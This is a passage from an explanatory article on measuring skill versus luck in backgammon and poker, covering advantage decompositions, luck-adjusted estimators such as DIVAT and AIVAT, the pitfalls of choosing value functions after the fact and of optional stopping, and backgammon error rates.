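where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and then following π. Nature's advantage for moving the game to state s′ is

B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a].

In each step, the reward plus the change in V equals A + B. Adding up the steps cancels the values in between, as before, and leaves

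return = V(s₀) + ΣA + ΣB,

where s₀ is the starting state. Pan and Schölkopf also include a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, but we can set it to 1 for a game that ends. They call the A terms skill and the B terms luck, and they use the equation as the basis for a learning algorithm.

Suppose the reference policy for Ann's choice between $200 and the wheel is a coin toss. That policy is worth $220. Spinning is worth $240, so Ann's decision to spin has an advantage of +$20. The wheel then stops on a losing number, which is luck of −$240. Her return is 220 + 20 − 240 = $0.

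*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a standard decomposition in probability theory. Like the B terms, the A terms average zero if the agent follows π. Each term is therefore uncorrelated with the earlier ones, so the variance of the return splits into a part from actions and a part from chance. For a visitor who tosses the coin, the choice contributes 20² = 400 to the variance. The wheel contributes 14,400 half of the time, or 7,200 on average. The choice therefore accounts for about 5% of the total variance of 7,600.

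### Skill compared with whom?

The size of a skill term depends on the reference policy. If the reference is perfect play, V(s) is the highest Q available in that state, so A is never above zero and the best possible score is zero, as in an error count. If the reference is an average player, any decision better than that player's average in that state scores above zero.

| Visitor | Reference policy | Starting value | Skill | Luck | Return |
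|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann spins and loses | Toss a coin | $220 | +$20 | −$240 | $0 |
| Ben takes the cash | Toss a coin | $220 | −$20 | $0 | $200 |
| Ann spins and loses | Always spin | $240 | $0 | −$240 | $0 |
| Ben takes the cash | Always spin | $240 | −$40 | $0 | $200 |

Ann's decision is $40 better than Ben's with either reference. In a single-agent game, the difference between two players' long-run averages also doesn't depend on the reference, as long as the values are exact. If a player follows policy μ, the average total of the A terms is the value of μ minus the value of π, so changing π moves every player's average by the same amount.

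It can affect which individual decisions look good. In an example from Erdmann's *The Characterization of Chance and Skill in Games* (2010), a player must choose between a difficult position and a coin toss. The difficult position is worth +1 with perfect play, but this player would get +1 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time and −4 half the time, an average of −2. The coin toss leads to 0 or −2, an average of −1. Suppose the player picks the coin toss 60% of the time, picks it this time and loses.

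| Reference policy | Starting value | Choosing the toss | Losing the toss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect play | +1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2 |
| The player's own habits | −1.4 | +0.4 | −1.0 | −2 |

The choice is a serious mistake by the first standard and a sensible decision by the second, and both rows are correct. The player can use the first row to see what there is to gain by learning to handle the difficult position, and the second to decide what to do today.

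Using each player's own habits as the reference moves differences in ability into the starting value. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and Ann beats Ben in 60% of even games, her starting value against him is +0.2 and her skill terms average zero. A player who always makes the same move in a given position gets a skill term of exactly zero for it, however good or bad it is. To compare players, we therefore need to use the same reference for all of them.

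### Four hard cases

Suppose two backgammon moves both leave an equity of +0.1, but after one of them the next roll will swing the equity by 0.6 either way. Ann chooses the riskier move and the roll goes well. By the identity, she gets no credit for the 0.6, even though she chose to take the risk, because her choice didn't change the average. She would also get no blame if the roll went badly. If the riskier move had been worth only +0.05, choosing it would count as an error of 0.05 even when it won the game.

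*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a test problem of this kind. An agent's first action leads either to a skill branch, where its final action decides whether it earns the reward, or to a coin branch, where a coin flip decides regardless of what the agent does later. Ignoring discounting, the skill branch is worth 1 with correct play and the coin branch is worth 0.5. An agent that takes the coin branch and wins gets the maximum return of 1, which splits into 1 for the value of perfect play, −0.5 for skill and +0.5 for luck.

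Taking a risk can still be skilful when the match score favours it, but the riskier position then has a higher match equity, so the skill term already includes the gain.

**An opponent's blunder** In Zare's equation, Ann's net skill goes up when Ben makes a mistake, even if all her own moves were forced. White and Bowling's *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* does the same for games in general, by including all the players' actions in one player's skill term. The usual single-agent view counts the blunder as luck. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats other agents' actions as luck because they are among the external factors that an agent doesn't control.

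In the earlier game, where Ann gave up 0.2, Ben gave up 0.5 and Ann won, Zare would record skill of +0.3 and luck of +0.7. If Ben's errors count as luck, Ann has skill of −0.2 and luck of +1.2, but that luck no longer averages zero, because Ben will keep making mistakes. Fixing this requires calculating the starting value against Ben as he really plays. If he typically gives up 0.5 a game, a perfect player starts at about +0.5 against him, and Ann's result becomes 0.5 for the starting value, −0.2 for her errors and +0.7 for luck.

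It seems clearest to report separate figures for the dice, Ann's decisions and Ben's decisions. Even then, the figure for Ben's decisions may include some of Ann's skill, because she may have given up 0.05 on purpose to reach a position that Ben was likely to misplay.

Zinkevich and colleagues describe a poker hand in which Alice has two jacks and Bob has the six and five of hearts. The first three shared cards include two more sixes, and Bob wins nine small bets. If we start counting before the deal, the jacks are good luck for Alice and the sixes are bad luck, but if we start after the deal, the jacks are part of her starting value. Her skill terms are the same either way. Zinkevich and colleagues judge that she outplayed Bob, partly because she checked and called in the last round, where a typical player would have bet and lost more.

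They don't call Bob's decision to stay in the hand before the flop a mistake, although he would have folded if he had seen the jacks. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the Pan–Schölkopf equation to problems with hidden information. It replaces the state with the player's history of observations, and luck becomes the change in value caused by the next reward and observation.

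Backgammon's equivalent of the deal is the roll that decides who starts. Starting is worth 0.0543 points on average, and one player claimed in an online discussion that GNU Backgammon was wrong to count this as luck. Chow and Reichert (2022) replied that this was correct, and that subtracting the 0.0543 would make winning the opening roll look less lucky than it is. They were right if the game begins before that roll, when neither side has an advantage. In heads-up poker, the players swap seats after every hand, so nobody gets the better seat by luck and its value belongs in the starting value.

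**One's own coin toss.** A good poker player often has to randomise. In the earlier example, where the opponent had a 40% chance of bluffing, a call was worth $20 and a fold $0. A player who tosses a coin to choose between them has an expected value of $10. When the player's own policy is the reference, calling scores +$10 and folding −$10, and Pan and Schölkopf's equation counts both as skill, even though the player was no more skilful on the hands where the coin came up "call".

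*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) treats a player's choices as chance events, like the cards, when the player's policy is known. Compared with always calling, randomising then costs $10 every time, and the coin adds or takes away another $10, which is luck. This grades the policy, not the action it happened to produce. It also requires knowing the probability of each action, which is possible for many programs but rarely for people.

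### Jellyfish against Snowie

To test the equation, Zare had Jellyfish play a one-point match against another strong program, Snowie. A win counted +1 and a loss −1, so the match started with a value of 0. Jellyfish won. Zare then used quick evaluations by Snowie to estimate the luck in every roll, averaging over all possible rolls to get the value before each one. These are five of the rolls, from Jellyfish's side.

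| Roll | Average before | Value after | Luck for Jellyfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 14, Snowie rolls 5-5 | 0.112 | 0.303 | +0.191 |
| Move 17, Jellyfish rolls 5-5 | 0.284 | 0.618 | +0.334 |
| Move 18, Snowie rolls 2-1 | 0.499 | 0.546 | +0.047 |
| Move 19, Jellyfish rolls 6-5 | 0.626 | 0.593 | −0.033 |
| Move 24, Jellyfish rolls 6-6 | 0.451 | 0.932 | +0.481 |

Zare gives Jellyfish's total luck as +0.865, which leaves net skill of 1 − 0.865 = +0.135, or 6.8 percentage points of winning chance. But the total seems to contain an error. Subtracting the average from the value after each roll and adding the results over the whole match gives +0.709, and the two totals agree only if we reverse the signs of three of Snowie's late rolls. The corrected estimate of net skill is 1 − 0.709 = +0.291, or nearly 15 percentage points.

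Jellyfish appears to have played better by either total, but a direct count of the errors by Snowie, at its strongest setting, showed the opposite. By that count, Jellyfish's mistakes lowered its winning chance by 0.98 percentage points, while Snowie's own mistakes lowered its chance by only 0.17. Jellyfish's play of 5-5 on move 17 accounted for 0.62 of the 0.98.

The table shows how the first estimate can be so far off. After Snowie played its 2-1 on move 18, the quick evaluation put Jellyfish at 0.546. On the next line, the average over Jellyfish's possible rolls puts it at 0.626. Neither player rolled between the two figures, and analysis at the strongest setting showed no mistake in Snowie's move, so most or all of the 0.080 gap is probably a difference between the two evaluations. Subtracting luck from the result leaves all such gaps in the skill estimate. They should cancel out over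 many matches, but in one match they can easily be larger than the real difference between two strong players.

Counting errors avoids that noise, but the count depends on Snowie's evaluations. If Snowie misjudges a type of position, it will count Jellyfish's correct plays there as errors, and more matches will not remove this bias. The first estimate is right on average but very imprecise, while the error count is precise but may favour players who choose the same moves as Snowie. Zare thought the error count was probably closer to the truth for this one match, despite its bias.

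### When luck and skill don't add up

Users of GNU Backgammon sometimes notice that its luck and error totals don't match the result. In September 2025, Francesco Ariis sent the program's mailing list these figures, in percentage points of match-winning chance, from a match that player A won.

| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Lost through errors | 39.614 | 64.202 |
| Luck | +37.250 | −2.534 |

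Player A's chance of winning rose from 50% to 100%, so net luck and net skill should add up to 50. Net luck was 37.250 + 2.534 = 39.784, and net skill was 64.202 − 39.614 = 24.588. Their sum is 64.372, which is 14.372 too high.

We can also use either figure to work out the other. Subtracting the luck from the result gives a net skill of 10.216, less than half the 24.588 from the error count. Subtracting the skill gives a net luck of 25.412. (Ariis's message has 29.412 because it subtracts 20.588 instead of 24.588.) By both methods, player A outplayed player B, but we can't say whether the margin was about 10 points or 25.

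Zare's equation is exact only if each position has one value, used both at the end of one turn and at the start of the next. Here, the luck and error totals come from separate calculations that can value the same position differently, so the intermediate values don't cancel. Veldhuizen wrote in reply to Ariis that the two methods would always agree only if the program valued every position perfectly.

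*Question on Luck Analysis* (Shaw, 2010) describes a game that isolates the fault in the luck total. GNU Backgammon played itself without the doubling cube and then analysed the game. Because the analysis used the same setting as the play, it found no errors and gave both sides the top rating, "Supernatural". With net skill of zero, the winner's luck should have been +1. The program reported +1.133, which left the winner with a luck-adjusted result of −0.133. Shaw calculated that the discrepancy averaged only 0.0026 points for each of the 51 moves.

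Christian Anthon, who explained the result to Shaw, suggested imagining a program that values every position at zero. It would measure no luck, so it would count every result entirely as skill. Its estimates would equal the raw results, so they would be unbiased but just as noisy.

Nis (2003), in *Luck analysis question*, shows why smaller faults cancel out as well. Suppose the program undervalues your position by 0.2 whenever you roll a 4-3, which happens one time in 18. When you roll it, your measured luck is about 0.189 too low. On every other roll it is about 0.011 too high, because the mistake also lowers the average that the program subtracts. The other rolls are together 17 times as likely as a 4-3, so the errors average to zero.

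An error count has no such balancing mechanism, and Veldhuizen warns that a program's misjudgements may not cancel out in it and can even accumulate. The luck total has a more practical weakness. According to GNU Backgammon's *Luck analysis* page, the program normally calculates luck from its shallowest evaluations, without looking ahead. Veldhuizen recommends a deeper setting, which he expects to bring the two estimates closer together but not make them equal.

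## Scores with the luck removed

Poker researchers use luck-adjusted scores to get clear results from matches of a few thousand hands. In an older method, the organisers deal the same cards more than once, so they need no program to measure luck.

### Dealing the same cards twice

In heads-up poker, Ann and Ben can play a hand and then play it again with their private cards swapped. If Ann wins $50 with the better cards and Ben then wins $80 with them, Ben is $30 ahead over the two hands. Players call these duplicate deals, a name that comes from bridge. In duplicate bridge, every North–South pair plays the same deals, and the organisers compare its score only with those of the other North–South pairs. The Claudico match and Game Arena both used duplicate deals.

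*Baseline* (Davidson, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) measured how much duplicate deals reduce the standard error in matches between programs from the 2011 Annual Computer Poker Competition. In two-player no-limit hold'em, the reduction ranged from 2% to 33%, depending on the pairing. The median was only 9%, which cuts the number of hands needed by about a sixth.

Billings and Kan point out in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions* that once two players act differently with the same cards, we can no longer compare the rest of the two hands, especially if one player folds and the other continues. Duplicate dice would probably help even less in backgammon, because after two different moves the same roll can be good for one player and bad for the other.

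The method is harder to use with more players because a full duplicate needs a hand for every seating order, which means six hands for three players and 720 for six. In the three-player competition, Davidson and colleagues found that duplicate deals increased the standard error for five of the nine programs, in one case by 40%.

People also remember hands, so the same person can't play both sides. Organisers use teams instead, with each member holding different cards from the same deal. The International Federation of Poker once ran a six-player contest this way, with teams of six. Playing 72 hands at each of the six final tables took 432 decks, all shuffled in advance. When someone turned over a card too early at one table, the organisers had to remove that hand from the results at all six.

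A team score also doesn't show how each player did. In a 1,000-hand match between two professionals and a program, one professional won 4 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) and the other lost 160. Their average was a loss of 78, with a 95% margin of error of 83. Pairing the hands reduced the margin to about 62, which made the team's loss statistically significant. But it didn't improve the estimate for the professional who had roughly broken even.

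### Subtracting something that averages zero

Davidson and colleagues propose instead having a program replay every deal against itself after the match and recording how much it wins or loses from each seat. If a human won 12 big blinds with cards that won 10 for the program, most of the profit probably came from the cards. In a zero-sum game where everyone is equally likely to get each seat, the program's self-play results average zero, so subtracting a share of them from the human's results favours no one.

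This reduced the margins of error for the two professionals, who were scored separately, by 18% and 19%. It also reduced the standard error for all nine programs in the three-player competition by 22% to 50%.

Statisticians call the self-play result a control variate, meaning a quantity that varies with the result and has an average we already know. If X is the result and Y is a control variate with an average of zero, the adjusted result is

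Z = X − cY.

For any constant c, Z has the same average as X. The variance is smallest when c is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of Y, which leaves

V(Z) = (1 − ρ²) V(X),

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance and a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%. Davidson and colleagues estimate c from the same hands they are scoring. That introduces a small bias, which disappears as the number of hands grows.

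### Why any value function will do

Self-play gives one correction for a whole deal. The method of Zinkevich and colleagues, which they call the advantage sum, makes a correction at every draw. Let h be everything that has happened before a draw, p(e | h) the probability of outcome e, and V a value function. If the outcome is e*, we add

k = Σ p(e | h) V(h, e) − V(h, e*)

to the result. This is the luck term with its sign reversed, so a good card lowers the adjusted score and a bad card raises it.

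These corrections leave the average unchanged. Before the draw, the average of V(h, e*) is Σ p(e | h) V(h, e), by the definition of an average, so the average of k is zero whatever the values of V. The players' choices affect which draws they reach, but the correction at each draw averages zero, so the total correction does too.

The proof requires the right probabilities for the draw and a value function that doesn't depend on how the draw turned out, but we don't need to know how anyone plays.

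Suppose Ann and Ben play a game in which the dealer draws two cards, each equally likely to be red or black. Given how they play, Ann wins $10 after two reds, $4 after red then black, and $2 after black then red. She loses $8 after two blacks. She wins an average of $2 per game.

With exact values, the game is worth $7 to Ann after a first red and −$3 after a first black. The average is $2, so a first red is $5 of good luck. A second red adds another $3 of luck, so her $10 result with the luck removed is 10 − 5 − 3 = $2.

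A rougher value function assigns $4 after a first red and −$2 after a first black. These average $1, so a first red counts as $3 of good luck and a first black as $3 of bad luck. The second card counts as $2 of good or bad luck. A third value function gets the first card backwards, with −$4 after red and +$4 after black, and ignores the second card.

| Cards | Actual result | Adjusted with exact values | Adjusted with rough values | Adjusted with backwards values |
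|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | $10 | $2 | $5 | $14 |
| Red, black | $4 | $2 | $3 | $8 |
| Black, red | $2 | $2 | $3 | −$2 |
| Black, black | −$8 | $2 | −$3 | −$12 |
| Average | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Standard deviation | $6.48 | $0 | $3.00 | $9.90 |

All the averages are $2. The rough values cut the variance from 42 to 9, so we would need less than a quarter as many games for the same precision. The backwards values more than double the variance, which makes them worse than no adjustment.

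The adjusted scores also reflect any change in skill. If Ann learned to lose only $4 after two blacks, her average would rise to $3. The average of every adjusted column would also rise to $3, even if nobody updated the values.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the true value function gives the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate, and that a value function close to the true one gives nearly the lowest. They also proved the converse of the result above, that every unbiased estimate is equivalent to an advantage sum with some value function.

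### From DIVAT to AIVAT

Researchers at the University of Alberta developed most of these methods for poker. Billings and Kan had been using a tool that compared each decision with the best one possible if all the cards were visible. They found that it favoured cautious players, because players who folded early reached the last betting round less often, and the tool counted the most mistakes in that round.

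Their replacement, DIVAT, values a position by working out how the betting would go if both players followed the same sensible, expert-written policy. In one example, Alfred has an ace and a king and Betty has a seven and a six. The last card completes Betty's straight, and she wins 11 small bets (the smaller of the two fixed bet sizes in limit poker). By DIVAT's measure, Alfred's decisions were 1.46 small bets better than hers.

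Billings and Kan tested DIVAT on a program that always calls and another that always raises. Neither program ever folds or has an advantage, so the true average is zero. But in two matches of 100,000 games, the winning margins were 0.026 and 0.030 small bets a game. In the first match, the lead grew so steadily that it looked like the result of skill. In the second, the eventual winner was about 650 small bets behind after 38,000 games and almost 2,000 ahead after 48,000. DIVAT reduced both winning margins to about 0.001 small bets a game and cut the variance by a factor of about 5.5.

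Billings and Kan built DIVAT, and Zinkevich and colleagues later proved it unbiased. They also tested it on a match between an expert and a program. After 500 hands, the expert's winnings were not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The DIVAT scores from the same hands gave a p-value below 0.0001.

DIVAT works only for two-player limit poker, where the bet sizes are fixed, because its values come from a policy written for that game. White and Bowling removed this restriction in 2009 with MIVAT, which learns its value function from past games. It starts from simple features, such as the strength of each hand multiplied by the size of the pot, and finds the weights that make the adjusted scores vary least. White and Bowling fitted the weights on 450,000 hands and tested them on 50,000 others.

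MIVAT cut the standard deviation by 58% in two-player limit poker, nearly as much as DIVAT did. The reduction was 23% in two-player no-limit poker, where no earlier tool existed, and 18% in six-player limit poker.

DIVAT and MIVAT correct only for the cards, so they need only the deck's probabilities. If one player is a program, we usually also know how often it would have taken each action with each hand. *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling* (Bowling, Johanson and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method, now called imaginary observations, that uses this information.

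Take the earlier example in which a player bets $100 into a $100 pot with every unbeatable hand and half of the worthless ones. Suppose that player is a program and a human calls with a middling hand. The program wins $200 if it has the strong hand and loses $100 if it is bluffing. The human couldn't see which it was and would have called either way. Since two thirds of the program's bets are with strong hands, we can score the hand as

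2/3 × 200 − 1/3 × 100 = $100,

whichever hand the program really had. The calculation uses the program's betting probabilities but not the human's. It does require a record of the human's cards, including any they folded, and Bowling and colleagues could not guarantee an unbiased estimate without one.

AIVAT, from Burch and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It corrects for each card, averages over the hands the program could have held, and corrects for the program's own random choices as if they were cards. Zinkevich and colleagues' theorem already covered any event with known probabilities, including a program's choices, but DIVAT and MIVAT did not correct for those choices.

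| Method | What it adds | Whose action probabilities it needs |
|---|---|---|
| DIVAT | Corrections for the cards, using an expert's betting policy | Nobody's |
| Imaginary observations | An average over the hands a player could have held | One player's |
| MIVAT | Values learned from old games | Nobody's |
| AIVAT | Corrections for a player's own random choices, combined with the methods above | At least one player's |

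Burch and colleagues first tested AIVAT on Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game made for research. When a near-perfect program played itself, the standard deviation of its score was 3.5 chips per game. MIVAT reduced it to 2.3, and adding imaginary observations reduced it to 1.9. AIVAT reduced it to 0.006, using the action probabilities of only one side.

That was the ideal case, because the values came from the same program playing itself. Against an opponent who called or raised at random, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 5.8 to 1.4. Adding the random player's action probabilities raised it to 1.8, probably because the values were based on a sensible opponent and so gave poor corrections for random choices.

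### Forty-four times fewer hands

The main test was DeepStack's match in late 2016, in which 33 professionals played 44,852 hands against the program. Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT requires 0.15² = 0.0225 times as many hands, or about one in 44, as they also report.

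The published margins of error for the whole match imply a smaller reduction in the number of hands needed. DeepStack won 49.2 ± 22.0 bb/100 in chips and 48.6 ± 4.0 after the adjustment. The adjustment cut the margin of error by 82%, so the same precision takes about 30 times fewer hands. For the 11 professionals who finished their 3,000 hands, the cuts ranged from 78% to 85%. With an 85% cut, detecting an edge of 5 bb/100 in heads-up play would take about 12,500 hands, down from the earlier estimate of 555,000.

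The adjustment made some individual results clear. Before it, Dmitry Lesnoy was 9 bb/100 ahead of DeepStack, with a margin of error of 75. After it, he was 41 bb/100 behind, with a margin of error of 14. The adjusted scores put DeepStack ahead of all 11 players who finished, and its lead was statistically significant against ten of them.

### How Pluribus lost chips and still came out ahead

Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player poker against five professionals and finished behind in chips. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives the published result alongside three new estimates made from the public record of the hands. Sandholm was one of Pluribus's two creators.

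| Method | Pluribus's win rate (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | −7.0 | 8.8 |
| MIVAT, with values fitted as in 2009 | −9.8 | 8.5 |
| MIVAT, with newer values | −2.5 | 9.9 |
| The same, giving less weight to uncertain scores | −2.2 | 7.5 |
| AIVAT | +4.8 | 2.5 |

The chip count was weak evidence that Pluribus was a losing player. The standard error was 8.8 bb/100, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 24 bb/100 to a win of 10, and a winning player could easily have had this result.

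AIVAT estimated that Pluribus lost 11.8 big blinds per 100 hands to bad luck, or about 1,180 over the match. Its actual loss was about 700 big blinds, so it would have won about 480 without the bad luck. Luck at least this bad would occur in about one such match in 12, by a rough calculation from the two standard errors.

The adjusted score is 1.9 standard errors above zero. A player who only broke even would do at least this well about 3% of the time, which passes the usual one-sided test at the 5% level. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that Pluribus was losing, gives just over 5%. This is good evidence that Pluribus was beating these professionals, though far weaker than the evidence for DeepStack.

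The table also shows how much the precision of the estimates depends on knowing the program's action probabilities. Only the AIVAT calculation used them. They aren't public, so outsiders can correct only for the cards, and their estimates are hardly more precise than counting chips.

Kim and Sandholm improved their own estimate by giving less weight to hands whose values were uncertain. They report that this needs 43% fewer hands than their equally weighted version, but that version was noisier than the chip count. Compared with the chip count, the saving is about 27%. The weighting can introduce bias if the weights are related to the scores. Kim and Sandholm estimated this bias at 0.3 bb/100, much less than the reduction in standard error.

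### Values chosen after the match

The theorem allows any value function, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the cards that came up. In the two-card game, suppose Ann drew red and then black and won $4. Someone who has seen her cards and wants her to look good can assign −$100 to a first red and +$100 to a first black, and ignore the second card. The two values average zero, so Ann's red card counts as $100 of bad luck, and her adjusted score is $104.

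If that person had chosen the same values before the draw, a first black would have lowered her score by $100 just as often. The estimate would have been very noisy but right on average. By choosing the values after the draw, they can make the correction go the way they want.

Kim and Sandholm did this with the Pluribus hands. They gave an adjustable value to each situation in the record and to each situation that a different card would have produced. Few poker situations occur twice, so there were enough values to fit almost anything. They then adjusted the values step by step to make the scores vary as little as possible.

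After 250 steps, all 14 players, including Pluribus, appeared to be winning more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), or 40 times a strong professional's edge. The standard errors were between 2.5 and 11.3 bb/100, so every result looked highly significant. But the players could not all have been winning, because a player can win chips only if another player loses them.

White and Bowling had minimised the same quantity but tested their values on hands they had not used for fitting, whereas Kim and Sandholm used the same hands for fitting and scoring.

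In a second experiment, they adjusted the values to make each player's win or loss look as significant as possible. Ten steps were enough to make each player appear to have won and, with different values, to have lost. All 28 results had p-values below 10⁻⁶³.

The remedy is to choose the value function before seeing the hands it will score. Burch and colleagues used values that DeepStack and other programs already had. Someone with only one set of hands can split them into ten parts and score each part with values learned from the other nine, as Kim and Sandholm did for their estimates of Pluribus's win rate. Kim and Sandholm know of no published evaluation that broke this rule, but a reader who sees only a final score can't tell whether somebody tried several value functions and kept the one that gave the most favorable result.

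Li, Chen and Huang (2026) prove in *AV-AIVAT* that the value function can keep learning during the match, as long as the values for each hand come only from earlier hands. The proof is the one above, applied to one hand at a time. In two tests on Leduc hold'em where the starting values assumed the wrong kind of opponent, this learning removed 77% and 79% of the extra variance those values caused.

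### Stopping at a good moment

Even with honest values, an evaluator can get a false result by watching the score and stopping once it looks decisive. The temptation to do this is strong in poker with language models because each hand is expensive, at $0.07 to $0.30 for the PokerSkill system.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval misses the true value 5% of the time if we choose the number of hands in advance and look once. If we look after every hand, each look is another chance for the interval to exclude zero by luck, and one such result is enough to mislead us.

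Li and colleagues measured how often repeated checking produces false positives, using 71,439 luck-adjusted hands played by 15 language-model players. They shifted each player's scores to average exactly zero, then drew hands from the pool to simulate 2,000 matches of up to 5,000 hands. In each match, an evaluator checked a 95% interval after every hand from the 30th and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero. This happened in 1,227 matches, a false-positive rate of 61%. Half of these false results came within 59 hands.

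A confidence sequence repairs this. It is a series of intervals, one after each hand, wide enough that the whole series contains the true value with 95% probability:

P(the true value is inside the interval at every t) ≥ 0.95,

where t is the number of hands so far. An evaluator can then look as often as they like and stop whenever they like, because the guarantee already covers every possible stopping point.

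Li and colleagues use two kinds. The asymptotic kind adapts to the variation in the scores, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of many hands. After t hands with standard deviation s, it extends on each side of the average by

s × √[ 2(tρ² + 1) / (t²ρ²) × ln( √(tρ² + 1) / 0.05 ) ],

where ρ is now a setting that determines when the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary one. When tρ² is 10, for example, the interval extends about 3.0 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

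When the ordinary interval gave its 1,227 false results, the asymptotic interval contained zero in all but one case. But when an evaluator monitored only the asymptotic interval for all 5,000 hands, it wrongly excluded zero in 10.4% of matches, twice the intended rate. With a true edge of 10 bb/100, it correctly excluded zero in 81% of matches, after a median of about 960 hands.

The exact kind has a guarantee for any number of hands, but someone must first prove a limit on how large a single score can be. If no score can exceed B in either direction, the margin of error after t hands is at least

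4B × ln(2 / 0.05) / t,

however little the scores vary. With stacks of 200 big blinds, B is 200, and a margin of one big blind per hand takes at least 2,950 hands even if every hand has the same score.

This explains why, in the paper, AIVAT reduced the number of hands needed much more under the asymptotic method than under the exact one. AIVAT reduced the variance of the 15 players' results by a median factor of 54, cutting the standard deviation by 86%, close to the figure for DeepStack. To reach a margin of one big blind per hand, the unadjusted results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as the adjusted ones under the asymptotic method, but only 1.37 times as many under the exact method. The exact method requires at least 2,950 hands, however much luck is removed.

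Even the 1.37 isn't fully guaranteed, because nobody has proved a limit for adjusted scores in no-limit hold'em. A player can't lose more than 200 big blinds in a hand, but the corrections can push an adjusted score beyond that. Li and colleagues did prove a limit for Leduc hold'em, but such proofs can be conservative. Their limit for the adjusted score is 117, while a player can win at most 13 chips.

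The 74-fold reduction also applies to a very loose target, a margin of one big blind per hand. That is 100 bb/100, or 20 times a strong professional's edge. With a margin half as large, the adjusted results needed a median of 57 hands, while none of the unadjusted results reached the target in the 4,000 to 5,000 hands available. For a margin of 5 bb/100, the adjusted results would need about 100 times as many hands, or about 5,700, because the number needed grows with the square of the precision.

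Li and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted score of every hand, the stopping rule, and a record of where the values came from, so that others can check the result. Anyone can then recalculate the interval as it stood when the evaluator stopped, without playing more hands.

### What no adjustment can fix

An unbiased adjustment estimates the same average as the chip count, but more precisely. If that average is the wrong thing to measure, the adjusted score measures the wrong thing too. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always played rock would still look perfect against an equilibrium player.

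Billings and Kan had two versions of their own program play 800,000 hands against each other, and the older version won. They warn that it may not be the better player, because it is common in poker for A to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. Likewise, adjusting for luck doesn't show whether Grok 4's profit against other language models matters more than its heavy loss to GTO Wizard AI.

Human opponents also change how they play during a match. In a 7,030-hand match that Billings and Kan analysed, the professional Gautam Rao began very aggressively, found that this didn't work against the program, and became more patient. An average over the whole match doesn't describe either way of playing, and it may poorly predict the result of the next match.

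The evaluator also has to choose which result to measure, such as chips or matches won, before removing luck from it. In a second series, DeepStack played each match until one player had all the chips, and it won 14 of 28. Burch and colleagues applied AIVAT to match wins instead of chips, using each player's share of the chips as the value function. They estimated DeepStack's chance of winning a match at 59%, with a margin of 1.8 percentage points.

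With more than two players and several prizes, a luck-adjusted score can rate the same decision as a gain or a loss depending on whether it counts chips or prize money. The earlier 55% tournament bet, for example, would on average score as a gain in chips but a loss in prize money.

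## Error rates judged by a reference player

An error rate adds up the expected value that a player gave up, as judged by a strong program. Unlike a luck-adjusted score, which starts from the result of a game, it doesn't use the result at all. This appeals to backgammon players because a long match has only one result but contains hundreds of decisions.

### Performance Rating

Backgammon's usual error rate is called Performance Rating, or PR. Strehl (2026), in *PureTD*, gives the formula as

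PR = 500 × (total equity lost) / (number of counted decisions).

The equity lost on a decision is the value of the best move minus the value of the move played, both estimated by a judging program, usually eXtreme Gammon. A PR of 1 means an average loss of 0.002 points per decision. A PR of 4 or less qualifies a player for the title of Grand Master, and a PR below about 2 is generally considered superhuman.

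The count leaves out moves where the dice allowed only one legal play, because the player could not have made an error. It includes every reply to a double, but a decision not to double counts only if it was close. blunderDB's *Statistics model* sets the limit at 0.16 points of equity, following GNU Backgammon's code.

Madsen (2026), in *Explore EMG Normalization*, describes a decision that we can check by hand. A player has two checkers left, on the 6-point and the 3-point, and has a 2 to play. The opponent has four checkers on the 1-point and will finish next turn only by rolling a double, which happens one time in six. Otherwise, the player gets one more roll and must take off both checkers with it.

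| Move | Checkers left on | Rolls that take off both | Chance of winning | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-point to 4-point | 4 and 3 | 17 of 36 | 5/6 × 17/36 = 39.4% | −0.213 |
| 3-point to 1-point | 6 and 1 | 15 of 36 | 5/6 × 15/36 = 34.7% | −0.306 |

The equities are for a game in which nobody doubles again. Moving the checker on the 3-point is then an error of 0.093 points, regardless of later rolls. If it were the player's only error in a match with 230 counted decisions, the PR would be 500 × 0.093 / 230 = 0.2.

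### Noise and difficulty

An error rate doesn't depend directly on who won, but it is still noisy because it averages a limited sample of decisions. Madsen (2025), in *Confidence intervals for PR*, measured this noise using 163,530 decisions that he and his opponents made in his online matches. He gets 70% to 75% of his checker plays exactly right, and a few large errors account for much of his loss. He loses about 0.011 points per decision on average, with a standard deviation of 0.038.

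A player makes about 230 counted decisions in a 17-point match. The 95% margin of error on the PR is therefore

1.96 × 500 × 0.038 / √230 ≈ 2.5.

Madsen's long-run PR is 5.3, so he can expect a PR between about 2.8 and 7.8 in a single match of that length. His margin is about 2.5 either way, compared with about 3.5 for his opponents, who make more large errors, and 1.6 for one especially strong friend.

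Madsen also compared two tournaments in which he had PRs of 4.4 and 6.4, with over 1,200 decisions in each. The difference is 2.0 ± 1.5, with a p-value of 0.009. The p-value probably overstates the evidence that he played worse in the second tournament, because he tested this pair after noticing that the second had gone badly. His formula also treats every decision as independent, although one misunderstood position can produce several errors in a row. Strehl allows for such runs of errors by resampling whole games instead of single decisions.

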